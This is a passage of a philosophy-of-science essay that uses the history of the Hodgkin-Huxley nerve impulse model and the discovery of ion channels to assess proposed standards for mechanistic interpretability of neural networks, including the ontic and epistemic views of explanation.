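Agreement between measurements does not always show that a thing is real, though, because measurements once agreed in a way that seemed to support the ether. In 1856 Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch used purely electrical experiments to measure a constant, which came out as a speed of about 310,700 kilometres per second. Fizeau had measured the speed of light as about 314,900. Maxwell concluded correctly that light is an electromagnetic wave, but he also thought it travelled in the same medium that carried electric and magnetic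 forces, and there is no such medium. The two measurements were good evidence about a speed, but a wave can have a speed without a medium. Perrin, by contrast, measured the number of molecules in a mole, and it is hard to see how that number could be right if there were no molecules. Craver later made detection by several independent methods one of his criteria for real parts.

Perrin got this far with very few of the causal steps. He never followed the individual collisions between molecules and a grain, and he wrongly pictured molecules as hard elastic balls. His calculation needed only their average energy, so the mistake did not affect the result.

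## The nerve impulse: accurate equations before the parts were known

Nerve physiologists around 1950 were in roughly the opposite position to Perrin. They could follow the electrical events in a nerve fibre to within a fraction of a millisecond, but nobody knew which parts of the fibre's surface caused them.

A nerve cell sends signals along a thin fibre, the *axon*. At rest, the inside of the axon is 60 to 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. In an *action potential*, or nerve impulse, the inside rises rapidly to about +35 millivolts, drops slightly below its resting value and then returns to it. For a short time afterwards, the axon responds weakly to a new stimulus, or not at all.

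Ions, which are charged atoms, carry the currents. Sodium is more concentrated outside the axon and potassium inside it. Each kind of ion has a balance voltage, at which the electrical force on it offsets its tendency to spread out, so that as much enters the axon as leaves. For sodium this voltage is far above the axon's resting voltage, and for potassium it is a little below.

A stimulus that raises the voltage by several millivolts increases the membrane's *conductance* to sodium, or how easily sodium gets through. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage, which increases the conductance further. Then the sodium conductance falls while the potassium conductance rises, and potassium flows out until the voltage is back down. Meanwhile, current from the active stretch of axon sets off the next stretch, so the impulse travels.

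Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked this out on the giant axon of the squid. Huxley (2002), in *From overshoot to voltage clamp*, recalls that in 1945 they published four possible explanations of why the inside becomes positive, "all of which were wrong". The *voltage clamp* helped them most. It is a circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage by supplying whatever current that takes. Normally voltage changes conductance, which in turn changes voltage. The clamp breaks this loop, so an experimenter can measure how voltage affects conductance. When Hodgkin and Huxley replaced the sodium in the sea water with choline, an ion that can't cross the membrane, only the potassium current remained. They subtracted it from the total to get the sodium current. According to Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini (2025), in *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, the experiments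 behind all five of their famous papers took about a month in the summer of 1949.

### The current equation, term by term

The last of those papers, by Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, contains this equation:

I = C × dV/dt + GK × n⁴ × (V − VK) + GNa × m³h × (V − VNa) + GL × (V − VL)

Here I is the total current through a square centimetre of membrane, and V is how far the voltage is above its resting value. (The original paper has the signs the other way round.) The four terms are:

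- C × dV/dt is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge as a capacitor does. C is about 1 microfarad, and dV/dt is how fast the voltage is changing.
- GK × n⁴ × (V − VK) is the potassium current. This is Ohm's law, conductance times voltage difference. VK is potassium's balance voltage, 12 millivolts below rest. GK is the largest possible potassium conductance, 36 millisiemens, and n⁴ is the fraction of it in use.
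- GNa × m³h × (V − VNa) is the sodium current, with a largest conductance of 120 millisiemens and a balance voltage 115 millivolts above rest.
- GL × (V − VL) is a small leak of chloride and other ions, with a fixed conductance of 0.3 millisiemens and a balance voltage 10.6 millivolts above rest.

The quantities n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with time. For n the rule is

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

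where α and β are rates that depend only on the voltage. If the voltage stays fixed, n settles at α ÷ (α + β). At rest, the formulas that Hodgkin and Huxley fitted to their data give α = 0.0582 and β = 0.125 per millisecond, so n = 0.0582 ÷ 0.1832 ≈ 0.318. Its fourth power is about 0.01, so a resting axon uses about 1 percent of its maximum potassium conductance. With the voltage clamped 100 millivolts higher, n settles at 0.96 and n⁴ at 0.86. So n has only tripled, but the conductance has grown more than eightyfold.

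The same kind of calculation for sodium gives m = 0.053 and h = 0.596 at rest, so m³h is about 0.00009. The potassium current is then 36 × 0.0102 × 12 ≈ 4.4 microamperes outward. Sodium brings in about 1.2 microamperes and the leak about 3.2. The three currents cancel, as they must for the voltage to stay constant. This doesn't test the equation, though, because Hodgkin and Huxley chose VL to make them cancel.

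### Why a fourth power, and what it was worth

The powers in the equations come from the shapes of the conductance curves. When the clamp suddenly raises the voltage, the potassium conductance rises very slowly at first, but when the voltage drops back, the conductance starts falling at once. A quantity that rises exponentially towards its new value has no slow start, but its fourth power does. Suppose n rises from 0 towards 1 as 1 − e⁻ᵗ, with t in units of its time constant. At t = 0.1, n has reached 9.5 percent of its final value, while n⁴ is still below 0.01 percent. When n falls from 1 towards 0 instead, n⁴ loses a third of its value in the same time.

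A fifth or sixth power would have matched the delay better, but Hodgkin and Huxley decided that the improvement wasn't worth the extra complication. A cube was enough to match the rise in sodium conductance. They also needed the factor h because sodium conductance falls even when the voltage stays high, which physiologists call *inactivation*. One variable with a more complicated rule might have replaced both m and h, but they chose two variables because they were easier to use.

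They also suggested a possible physical picture in which potassium can cross at a given spot only when four charged particles in the membrane are all in the right position. If each is there independently with probability n, all four are there with probability n⁴. For sodium there would be three such particles, and a fourth that can block the way.

The equations did very well on facts that had not been used to fit them. To find the speed of a travelling impulse, Hodgkin and Huxley guessed a speed and calculated the voltage step by step. If the guess was wrong, the voltage headed towards plus or minus infinity, so they adjusted the guess until the voltage returned to rest. This gave a speed of 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 in the real axon. The equations also reproduced the impulse that real axons fire after the experimenter switches off a current that has been holding the inside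 more negative than usual. The negative voltage lowers n and raises h, so when the current stops, less potassium leaves to offset the sodium coming in. The equations' worst failure was to overestimate the exchange of potassium ions, and Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for this.

None of this persuaded them that the particles existed. They wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind, because equations of a very different form could probably have fitted equally well.

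An earlier mistake may have made Hodgkin and Huxley careful. Their first idea was that a negatively charged carrier molecule picks up a sodium ion and carries it across the membrane. The current-voltage relation they calculated for this carrier agreed reasonably well with measurements taken 0.2 milliseconds after a voltage step. But the carriers would have had to move inward first, producing a large outward current before the inward one, and they recorded no such current.

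In the sentence after the warning, they say more confidently that fairly simple changes in permeability, of the kind they had measured, are "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena they had calculated. Philosophers have been arguing over these two sentences since the 2000s.

### Craver's vocabulary for models that fall short

Craver relies heavily on the first of them in *When mechanistic models explain*. He counts parts of the 1952 model as a *phenomenal model*, which reproduces what a system does without describing what happens inside. Another of his examples is Balmer's formula for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. The wavelength in nanometres is 364.56 × k² ÷ (k² − 4), where k is a whole number above 2. For k = 3 this gives 656, which is hydrogen's red line. The formula is extremely accurate, but it doesn't explain why hydrogen glows red.

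Gaps in a mechanism sketch do little harm when the author draws them as empty boxes. They are more dangerous when the author covers them with a *filler term*, a word such as "encode" or "represent" that stands in for a missing step. Both words are common in descriptions of artificial neural networks. Craver doesn't object to filler terms as placeholders, but he worries that people forget they are placeholders and think they have understood something.

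A *how-possibly model* describes parts that could produce the phenomenon, whether or not they exist, while a *how-actually model* describes the parts that do produce it. For example, a slide rule can multiply numbers using two logarithmic scales, but people don't multiply that way.

A sketch lacks detail, whereas a how-possibly model lacks evidence. In 1952 the claim that sodium enters and potassium leaves was a sketch, but it was well supported. The claim about three particles and a blocker was quite specific but had almost no support.

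### From a disputed word to a protein

The 1952 papers never mention ion channels. Over the next fifteen years a few people began to use the word "channel", above all Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong, who suspected that sodium and potassium ions pass through separate pores. When both submitted talks with "channel" in the title to the 1966 meeting of the Biophysical Society, the session chair first banned the word. According to Catacuzzeno and colleagues, he then allowed it "provided it did not imply any mechanism", in effect insisting that it remain a filler term. A few years later Kenneth Cole, a senior figure in the field, read a draft review by Hille and worried that Hille was pushing his "channel arguments pretty far".

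Some of the early evidence came from poisons. Tetrodotoxin, found in certain fish, blocks the sodium current but not the potassium current, while a compound called TEA does the reverse. This made a single shared pathway unlikely, but two kinds of carrier would have explained the results as well as two kinds of channel.

Armstrong's experiments were evidence against carriers. He put a long-tailed relative of TEA inside a squid axon. The potassium current began normally and then died away, as though the molecule could get in only after the path had opened. Adding potassium outside the axon cleared the block faster. This makes sense if ions coming in through a tube push the molecule back out, and it is hard to reconcile with a carrier.

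Hille tested which ions could pass through the sodium path and estimated its narrowest point at 3.1 by 5.1 ångström. Hydroxyguanidinium got through but the smaller methylammonium did not, so size was not the only factor, and the walls had to be interacting with the ions that passed.

Another piece of evidence dates from 1952, when Hodgkin and Huxley reported that the sodium conductance grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 4 millivolts. If a single electron's worth of charge had to cross the membrane to let sodium through, the same growth would take about 25 millivolts. So roughly six charges must move, and their movement must itself be a small current. They looked for this *gating current*, didn't find it, and concluded that it could hardly be more than a few percent of the sodium current. In 1973 two groups recorded it, at about 2 percent of the sodium current's peak.

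The gating charge is a side effect that contributes nothing to the nerve's signal. Craver values it because two models can agree on the impulse and still differ about side effects like this one, which any how-actually model has to account for.

In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann pressed a fine glass pipette against frog muscle and recorded the current through single channels, which switched on and off in square steps of a few picoamperes. One picoampere is about six million ions a second. These channels open in response to a chemical. Later recordings of single sodium channels gave a conductance close to the 7 to 9 picosiemens that another group had already estimated from random fluctuations in the current through many of them.

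William Agnew and co-workers extracted the sodium channel from electric eel tissue using tetrodotoxin, which binds to it. The channel was a protein, and it conducted sodium when other researchers put it into artificial membranes. Shosaku Numa's group published its sequence in 1984. The chain has more than 1,800 amino acids and folds into four similar sections, each with a segment that carries regularly spaced positive charges. Later experiments showed that these segments move outward when the voltage rises, which opens the channel. X-ray images of a bacterial potassium channel appeared in 1998.

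The physical picture behind Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations was partly right. A potassium channel has four subunits, each with its own charged segment, which matches the n⁴ in their equation. A sodium channel also has four charged segments, but its equation has m³. Hodgkin and Huxley chose both powers because they were convenient and fitted well enough, and they had said that a fifth or sixth power would fit potassium better. Their particles were negative and moved inward, whereas the real segments are positive and move outward. Both carry charge in the same direction, so electrical recordings from outside cannot distinguish them. Craver calls the resemblance between the equations and the channels fortuitous. That seems fair for the number four but less so for the moving charge, which Hodgkin and Huxley inferred from the steepness of a curve and others later measured.

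### Five tests for a real part

Craver uses this history to draw up criteria for telling real parts from useful fictions. Sodium channels meet all five:

- Real parts have a stable cluster of properties. Channels have a known sequence and shape, let particular ions through, and respond in regular ways to voltage and to poisons.
- Several independent methods can detect them. Chemists can purify channels, and physiologists can record them singly or in bulk. This is the sort of agreement Perrin relied on for molecules.
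- People can use them to change other things. Closing sodium channels alters the membrane voltage, which in turn affects the potassium channels.
- They exist under the conditions in question. A structure that appears only in a damaged or heavily manipulated cell can't explain how a healthy one works.
- They are relevant to the explanandum. An axon with its sodium channels blocked has no impulse. The cell's DNA is just as real, but it doesn't belong in an explanation of the impulse's shape.

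An experimenter can test whether the channels are relevant to the impulse by disabling them and seeing whether the impulse disappears, or by injecting current into the cell and seeing whether the channels open. Craver admits that there is no sharp line at which the evidence becomes sufficient, and that his list is incomplete.

The criteria had different weaknesses in this case. Tetrodotoxin met the intervention criterion in the 1960s, years before anyone knew what it acted on. Purification alone would have given chemists a protein without showing that it conducts sodium in a living nerve. How specific the claim is also matters. The claim that something charged moves in the membrane when the voltage changes already had some support in 1952 and passed every later test, but the more specific claim that three particles move and a fourth blocks the way did not.

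### Do the equations explain the impulse?

Craver concludes that the equations alone do not explain the action potential. One reason is that an equation doesn't specify what causes what, the same problem as in the flagpole example. He also argues that n, m and h merely describe how conductance changes, so tables of numbers could replace them with no loss. Some process that nobody has identified must then explain why the conductance changes when it does.

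This verdict applies only to the equations taken alone. Craver agrees that they explain a good deal when combined with the circuit diagram and an account of how membranes and channels work. He also agrees that physiologists already had a partial explanation in 1952, since they knew that ions move towards their equilibrium potentials and that changes in the membrane's permeability produce the impulse.

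*Potential Controversies* (2017) challenges the idea that the equations were ever offered without a causal account. The 1952 paper includes plain causal statements, for example that the entry of sodium "causes the rising phase". The voltage clamp is also an intervention in Woodward's sense, since the experimenter sets the voltage and the conductance changes in response. On this reading, the famous warning meant only that the data could not decide between two sets of equations, which is compatible with a causal view.

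Because h is a separate factor from m, the equations also predicted that inactivation could be removed while the rest of the sodium current kept working. In 1973 Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas did this by putting an enzyme inside a squid axon. But the equations wrongly make inactivation depend directly on voltage. *Potential Controversies* takes this error as proof that the equations made causal claims, since a summary of data could not have been wrong about the mechanism. This is a good argument against anyone who says the equations were neither true nor false, but it doesn't show that n, m and h named anything.

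A related complaint is that the equations lack explanatory force because they were fitted to data. *Potential Controversies* replies by distinguishing two kinds of fitting. Someone can draw a straight line through points without any view about what produced them. Hodgkin and Huxley, however, had already assumed that something in the membrane switches between two states at rates that depend on voltage, and they used the data to find the rates. The strength of this reply depends on how good the assumption was. They had solid reasons to think that voltage controls the switching, but hardly any for the number of things that switch.

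Weber (2008), in *Causes without Mechanisms*, defends the equations differently. He argues that the model is explanatory despite the fitting and the false ideas about particles, because its generalisations hold under interventions and it is modular, meaning that one relation can change without disturbing the others. Tetrodotoxin is a good example of this modularity, since its effect is represented by setting the sodium term to zero and leaving the potassium term unchanged.

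Weber also gives physical laws a large part in the explanation. One is the Nernst equation, which gives an ion's balance voltage from its concentrations on the two sides of the membrane. At 6 °C, halving the sodium outside an axon should lower sodium's balance voltage by 24 × ln 2, or about 17 millivolts, and so reduce the height of the impulse. Hodgkin and Bernard Katz had found in 1949 that impulses shrink in diluted sea water. But the equation covers only the factor (V − VNa). It does not explain why the sodium conductance rises and falls within a few milliseconds, which the impulse requires.

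In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, Craver (2014) objects to Weber's earlier description of the model as a law that governs the action potential. On Craver's ontic conception, flows of ions produce impulses, and equations only describe how some of the components behave. The objection to "govern" is fair, but it leaves open whether the description is good enough to explain anything.

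### Missing detail or deliberate abstraction?

Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, thinks that leaving out the molecules was a strength of the model. In his view, the model shows how a whole cell's behaviour comes from a very large number of small events, and the inner workings of each event don't matter for that purpose.

Later measurements help his case. One estimate for the squid axon is 330 sodium channels per square micrometre, or 33 billion per square centimetre. Each channel is either open or shut and switches at random. If each has a one in ten chance of being open, about 3.3 billion per square centimetre are open at any moment, and chance alters that number by only about 0.002 percent. This is why a smooth quantity like m³h can describe channels that each switch abruptly. The total conductance is the sum of what the open channels contribute, much as the mass of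 the tungsten cube is the sum of its atoms' masses. That part of the account has no missing steps, but it does not explain what makes each channel open.

Levy's word "deliberately" is doubtful as history. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that the thickness and composition of the membrane were unknown and that their experiments were unlikely to reveal the molecular events. Abstraction usually means setting aside details that one already has. Hodgkin later said that they had "settled for the more pedestrian aim" of finding simple equations, and in his Nobel lecture Huxley called the equations a first approximation to the molecular mechanism. Both remarks suggest that they would have liked to know more. Still, physiologists continued to use equations of this form long after they had the channel's sequence, which suggests that Levy is right about what the model is good for, even if Hodgkin and Huxley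 had little choice about leaving out the details.

Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues against Kaplan and Craver's requirement that the variables in an explanatory model correspond to parts or features of the mechanism, and against their claim that more relevant detail makes a better explanation. Around 1960 Richard FitzHugh reduced the four changing quantities of the 1952 model to two, which can be drawn as a curve on a flat sheet. One quantity stands for everything that pushes the voltage up and the other for everything that brings it back. Neurons with quite different channels give curves of the same kind. Ross argues that the details in which these neurons differ can't explain the behaviour they share.

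Her argument works for that explanandum, but someone who wants to know why a particular neuron has stopped firing may need the details FitzHugh left out. It is also unclear how much the requirement excludes. Kaplan has said that at least one variable and one causal dependency must correspond to something real, and the 1952 equations easily meet that condition, since V is a real voltage and the sodium current is a real flow of sodium.

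Much of the dispute goes away once it is clear what is being explained. *Potential Controversies* distinguishes a "thin" action potential, the rise and fall of voltage that physiologists had recorded since the nineteenth century, from a "thick" one that includes the molecules. The 1952 account of the thin action potential names real ions and a real voltage, and gives the steps in the right order from stimulus to recovery. But it represents the causes of the membrane's changing conductance with n, m and h, which are filler terms that have numerical values but stand in for mechanisms not yet known.

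Craver's best argument for wanting more than accurate equations is that people who know the mechanism can control the system under a wider range of conditions. A physiologist with only the 1952 paper could calculate how cold, diluted sea water or a thicker axon would change an impulse. But they could not have predicted that an enzyme would remove inactivation only if it was put inside the axon, since the equations don't include a piece of protein that hangs into the cell.

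Knowing about the protein still left questions open. *Potential Controversies* points out that in 2017 researchers explained the opening of sodium channels by a "conformational change", a change in the protein's shape, and that this phrase played much the same role as "inactivation" had in 1952.

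## A 2025 proposal that accounts of networks must supply both

Physiologists took about thirty years to get from the equations of 1952 to the sequence of a channel protein. Researchers who study neural networks can read every number in the system from the start, so they have to decide which parts to name and which steps to give. Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed a standard for this in an October 2025 paper in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society.

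Under their definition, an account of a network counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- It is *model-level*, meaning that it explains the network itself. It leaves aside the surrounding software, which uses the network's probabilities to pick the next piece of text, calls tools or runs the network again.
- It is *ontic*, so the entities it names are real.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*, so it follows the causes from input to output with no unexplained gap.
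- It is *falsifiable*, so it makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

These conditions exclude a lot of useful work. Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it can be informative, but this is a way of studying the whole system, so it isn't model-level. Concept-based interpretability looks for human concepts in a network's activations without tracing causes from end to end. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude such work to give the label a definite meaning, not to criticize it, and they say the model-level condition mostly reflects where the field happened to settle.

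They acknowledge that this condition has a drawback. People mostly deal with systems built on networks, and an account of why a network gave one word a probability of 70 percent may not explain why an agent built on it spent a day on the wrong task.

The ontic condition is harder to apply than it looks. As an example of a non-ontic explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite work by Vikrant Varma and colleagues on networks that memorise their training data and only much later learn the general rule. Varma's group explained the switch by arguing that the circuit for the general rule is more "efficient". Ayonrinde and Jaburi count efficiency as a hypothesised metric, not a real entity. This seems too strict, because efficiency is a property of circuits as density is a property of metals, and we wouldn't call an explanation fictional for mentioning density.

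### Same output, different steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is something definite for an account of a network to get right. A network *generalises* when it handles inputs that were not in its training data. To do so, it must have learned some of the regularities in that data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the resulting internal structure as an explanation that researchers can extract, and they call the ideal version of this explanation the *ur-explanation*.

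An account has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. Formally, the account gives a state sᵢ for each layer i of the network, and it is faithful to the extent that sᵢ closely matches the network's activations xᵢ at every layer, for inputs from a chosen dataset. *Behavioural faithfulness* is weaker, since it requires only that the account and the network give the same outputs.

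A very small network shows the difference. It takes in one number and outputs its absolute value, so 3 and −3 both become 3. It has two neurons, with weights of 1 and −1. Each neuron multiplies the input by its weight and replaces a negative result with zero, and then the network adds the two neurons' outputs. For an input of −3, the multiplication gives −3 and 3, the neurons output 0 and 3, and the network outputs 3.

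An account on which the network squares its input and then takes the square root always gives the right output, so its behavioural faithfulness is perfect. But for an input of −3, the account's intermediate state is 9, and no neuron in the network has that value.

The definition doesn't specify what counts as a close match. If researchers may translate between the network's numbers and the account's, the false account matches at every step. For example, squaring the two neurons' outputs and adding the results gives 0² + 3² = 9, and the same calculation works for every input.

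Intervening on the two neurons shows that the squaring account is wrong. If we set them to 3 and 4, the account predicts √(3² + 4²) = 5, but the network adds them and gives 7. No input produces this combination, because every input leaves at least one of them at zero.

The formal definition doesn't require this test, since it covers only activations that ordinary inputs produce. Elsewhere Ayonrinde and Jaburi do ask for the causal structure to match at each stage, which is a stronger and better requirement. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes a framework called *causal abstraction* that makes this requirement precise. A researcher sorts the network's neurons into groups and assigns each group to one variable in the account. Changing a group in the network must then have the same effect as making the corresponding change to its variable.

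The definition also assumes that an account has a state for every layer, but a short account of a hundred-layer network will leave out most layers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say only that faithfulness comes in degrees.

### When a pattern represents something

Existence alone is a very weak requirement for a feature. In the two-number example from the first section, the direction (0.6, 0.8) supposedly represented French text. Every other direction, such as (0.8, 0.6), also exists, whether or not the network uses it. To be ontic in a useful sense, an account has to name patterns that actually have the role the account assigns them.

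Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their test from Jacqueline Harding, who in 2023 set out three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

- *Information*: the pattern correlates with the property, well enough that a small classifier, called a probe, can read the property off the activations.
- *Use*: the network relies on that information, so removing it makes the network worse at its task.
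- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern can be wrong. Patching it in from another input should make the network treat a text as having the property when it doesn't.

Mutual information is a standard measure for the information condition. If half of the texts are French, learning whether a text is French provides one bit of information. A pattern that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, for both kinds of text, carries about 0.53 bits.

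A pattern in a network's activations can carry information that the network doesn't use, so correlation isn't enough. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues give an example in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised badly. They also objected that a state is a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits its content. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better datasets and intervened on the activations to check whether doing so affected the output in the right way.

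The third condition is there because anything that represents something must be able to misrepresent it. A fuel gauge can give a wrong reading, which is part of why we say it represents the level of petrol in the tank. The weight of the petrol correlates perfectly with how much there is, but it can't misrepresent the amount.

Even together, the three tests may not settle what a pattern represents. If every French text in the data has accented letters and no other text does, a pattern for accents would pass the same tests as a pattern for French. The researcher would need French typed without accents to tell them apart. Harding made a similar complaint about one popular method of erasing information from activations, arguing that it cannot separate the property a researcher has in mind from others that occur with it.

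### Two arguments from success

Why believe that networks contain representations at all? Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer with the no-miracles argument, which they use twice.

They first treat the network as if it were a scientific theory. Networks predict data they were not trained on, in tasks from playing Go to writing code. They argue that this would be a miracle if nothing inside the networks corresponded even roughly to things and regularities in the world. They conclude that networks contain representations and that there is an ur-explanation to find.

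Then they apply the argument to the researcher's account of the network. Suppose the account correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations pass Harding's tests. It would be a great coincidence if such an account were unrelated to the ur-explanation, so we have reason to think it is approximately right.

Laudan's objection, that the ether theory was very successful too, applies to both steps. The first step is also weak because a network's success is often less surprising than Fresnel's. The bright spot was a new kind of phenomenon, whereas researchers usually test a network on more data of the kind it trained on. A network that tells cows from camels by the colour of the background could do very well on such a test. It would represent something real, but grass rather than cows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that some networks memorise answers or rely on bundles of faulty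 rules of thumb.

The first step also isn't needed to show that features are real parts of a network. A language model trained only on physics books from before 1880 would probably develop a feature for the ether. The ether doesn't exist, so the feature would match only how people wrote about it, but it could still be a real part of the network and help it predict the next word. Researchers need to know whether features match the world if they hope to learn biology from a network trained on proteins, but not if they only want to know how the network works.

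The second step is stronger because it rests on predictions about the network's insides as well as its outputs. Trust in it should depend partly on how often persuasive accounts of networks prove wrong, and the record is mixed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite three papers reporting interpretations that looked plausible but proved misleading. They also suspect that the statistical tests researchers now use on circuits are too lenient to establish explanatory faithfulness.

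They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique. Neither argument shows this. Repeated successful predictions may show that an account is at least partly right, but a different account may predict equally well, and researchers have found networks that several accounts fit.

Williams and colleagues criticise the wider assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without regarding any one level as the only real one. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one mechanism and also have its own mechanism, made of ion channels. They conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and change the network, rather than by whether it matches a unique underlying structure.

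The example of levels supports only part of this conclusion. Neurons and ion channels are both real, and the two descriptions fit together, so having several levels doesn't violate the ontic condition. The harder case is two descriptions at the same level that divide the network differently. If both predict equally well and support the same interventions, Williams and colleagues can accept both, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi must say that at most one matches the ur-explanation. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the best explanation depends on the reader's purpose and the precision it requires. Perhaps they mean that there is one ur-explanation and many useful summaries of it.

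### A complete trace meets all four conditions

A printout of every multiplication in a run is both ontic and causal-mechanistic, as explained in the first section. It also meets the other two conditions, because it concerns only the network and anyone can check it by running the network again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output.

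It is also far too long to read. A model with seven billion weights does roughly fourteen billion multiplications and additions for each piece of text. Reading one operation every second without stopping would take about 440 years.

In the companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the trace is a valid explanation but say it isn't a good one. To distinguish good explanations from valid ones, they list *explanatory virtues* from four traditions in the philosophy of science, three of which matter most to them.

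*Simplicity* can be measured by the number of entities an account mentions, the length of the account, or the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. These measures can disagree. An account that mentions one very complicated entity is simple by the first measure but not by the second.

*Fruitfulness* is an account's success with data that nobody had when it was devised. Their scoring guide gives the top mark only to accounts that hold up on data chosen to make them fail.

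An account is *hard to vary* if tinkering with it makes it worse. They define this with the quantity

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the account gives to the observed data. The account is hard to vary if no small change would increase this quantity. Suppose an account takes 100 bits to state and gives the data a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. With logarithms to base 2, its score is −10 − 100 = −110. Adding an exception for some awkward cases raises the probability to 2⁻⁴. If the exception takes 15 bits to state, the score falls to −119, so it isn't worth adding. If it takes only 3 bits, the score rises to −107, and the original account was not hard to vary.

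The trace does badly on this test, because slightly changing a single weight usually makes no difference to how well the network performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also mark it down on fruitfulness. This is more debatable because, although a trace of one input doesn't predict what the network will do with the next, anyone with the weights can trace any input and get the right output every time. Finally, they judge that the trace fails on simplicity.

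They present the virtues as signs that an explanation is true. The trace's fault is that nobody can take it in, even though every line of it is true. That fault concerns readers, so the four conditions leave out something that any usable account needs. The companion paper adds it with a standard that depends on who the explanation is for.

One method they favour, *compact proofs*, measures both sides of this trade-off. A researcher turns an account into a proof that the network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. The better the account, the shorter the proof and the higher the share it can guarantee. Imagine a network that reads four letters and names the one nearest the end of the alphabet. Without any understanding of the network, the researcher has to run it on all 26⁴ = 456,976 possible inputs, so the proof is a very long trace. If the network gives each letter a score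 and picks the highest, the researcher can instead check 26 scores and then work out how much the rest of the network could change them. As of 2025, nobody knew how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

### Physical parts in an abstract object

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's wording creates another difficulty. In the main paper, they say that ontic explanations consist of "real, physical entities", but also that neural networks are mathematical objects, "inherently abstract rather than physical systems". Together, these statements imply that no account of a network in terms of its own parts could be ontic.

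When a network runs, its activations are physical patterns of charge in memory chips, so an account could name these as the network's real parts. But the same network can run on very different machines, and we don't expect an explanation of how it processes French to change when the chips change.

Dropping the word "physical" is simpler. The companion paper requires only real entities within the model, which is enough to rule out an aether. Craver also takes a broad view of what can explain, and includes laws, symmetries and attractors among the candidates.

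The causal-mechanistic condition does need the physical computer, though. A mathematical function doesn't cause its values, any more than the number 3 causes the number 9. When researchers ablate or patch, they change one run of the network, and a run is a physical process that happens over time. It makes sense to describe the run in terms of weights and activations, just as physiologists describe a nerve in terms of voltages, and still hold that its causes are physical.

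Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat "ontic" and "causal-mechanistic" as two separate properties, and cite Salmon for both. But in 1984 Salmon wrote of "the causal/mechanistic version" of the ontic conception, so for him the causal theory was one form of the ontic view. On that view, the aether explanation of the fallen pen could not be causal-mechanistic without also being ontic. If explanations are causal structures in the world, the aether story isn't an explanation of either sort, because there is no aether.

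Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction works because it applies to written accounts, which can have the form of a causal chain and still name something that doesn't exist. But their ur-explanation is supposed to be inside the network before anyone has written anything. They are using "explanation" in two senses, and philosophers have argued about which one is correct since Salmon's day.

### Facts or representations?

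Craver, like Salmon, holds that the explanation is the fact itself, and he defends this view by looking at how people use the word "explain." A teacher called Jon can explain the action potential to his class, and the flow of ions across the membrane also explains it. But it would be absurd to say that Jon and the ions explain it, so the word must have two senses. Craver thinks the sense that applies to the ions is basic, because we judge lectures and models by it. If Jon taught that black holes inside the cell produce the action potential, his students might follow every word but would have only the illusion of understanding.

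William Bechtel, who has also written extensively about mechanisms in biology, takes the opposite view. He argues that explaining is something scientists do to learn more, and that it involves "not the mechanisms in the world, but representations of them".

Wright and van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, side with Bechtel. They agree that the word is ambiguous but deny that this shows there are explanations out in the world. Just as "the key opens the door" means that a person opens it with the key, "the moon explains the tides" could mean that a person can explain the tides by mentioning the moon. People also say that an orbit describes a planet's motion without concluding that there are descriptions in space.

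Wright and van Eck's other main objection is that if explanations are concrete causes, they can't have the generality that makes them scientifically interesting. Salmon and Craver's examples are single events, such as a photon setting off a detector, but scientists mostly want to explain kinds of events. The failure of Smith's pancreas may account for Smith's diabetes, but it isn't a scientific explanation of how bodies regulate blood sugar. A kind of event, such as the class of all hammerings, doesn't cause anything, so it can't be an explanation on this view either.

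The point about ordinary speech is more convincing than the one about generality. Craver can say that each body has its own mechanism and that a textbook describes what many of these mechanisms have in common. On his view, only the textbook's description is general, and it can still be right or wrong about the mechanisms.

Alisa Bokulich, another critic of the ontic conception, separates what explanations are from how they work. As Wright and van Eck report, she holds that someone can deny that explanations are things in the world and still accept that many of them work by citing causes. She also points out that defenders of the ontic view find it hard to speak naturally without calling their own models explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could use her distinction to require that an account of a network cite real causes, without claiming that the network already contains an explanation.

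Some philosophers of mechanism take a middle position, that a good explanation must both fit the facts and be something people can understand and use. Wright and van Eck think these philosophers concede the argument to Bechtel, since only a representation can fit or fail to fit anything.

Gim (2023), in *The ontic-epistemic debates of explanation revisited*, divides the dispute into separate questions. One is whether an explanation works by showing causes or by making its conclusion follow logically. Another is whether explanations are facts or representations. A third is whether to judge them by accuracy and completeness or by how intelligible and general they are. A person can take the ontic side on one question and the epistemic side on another.

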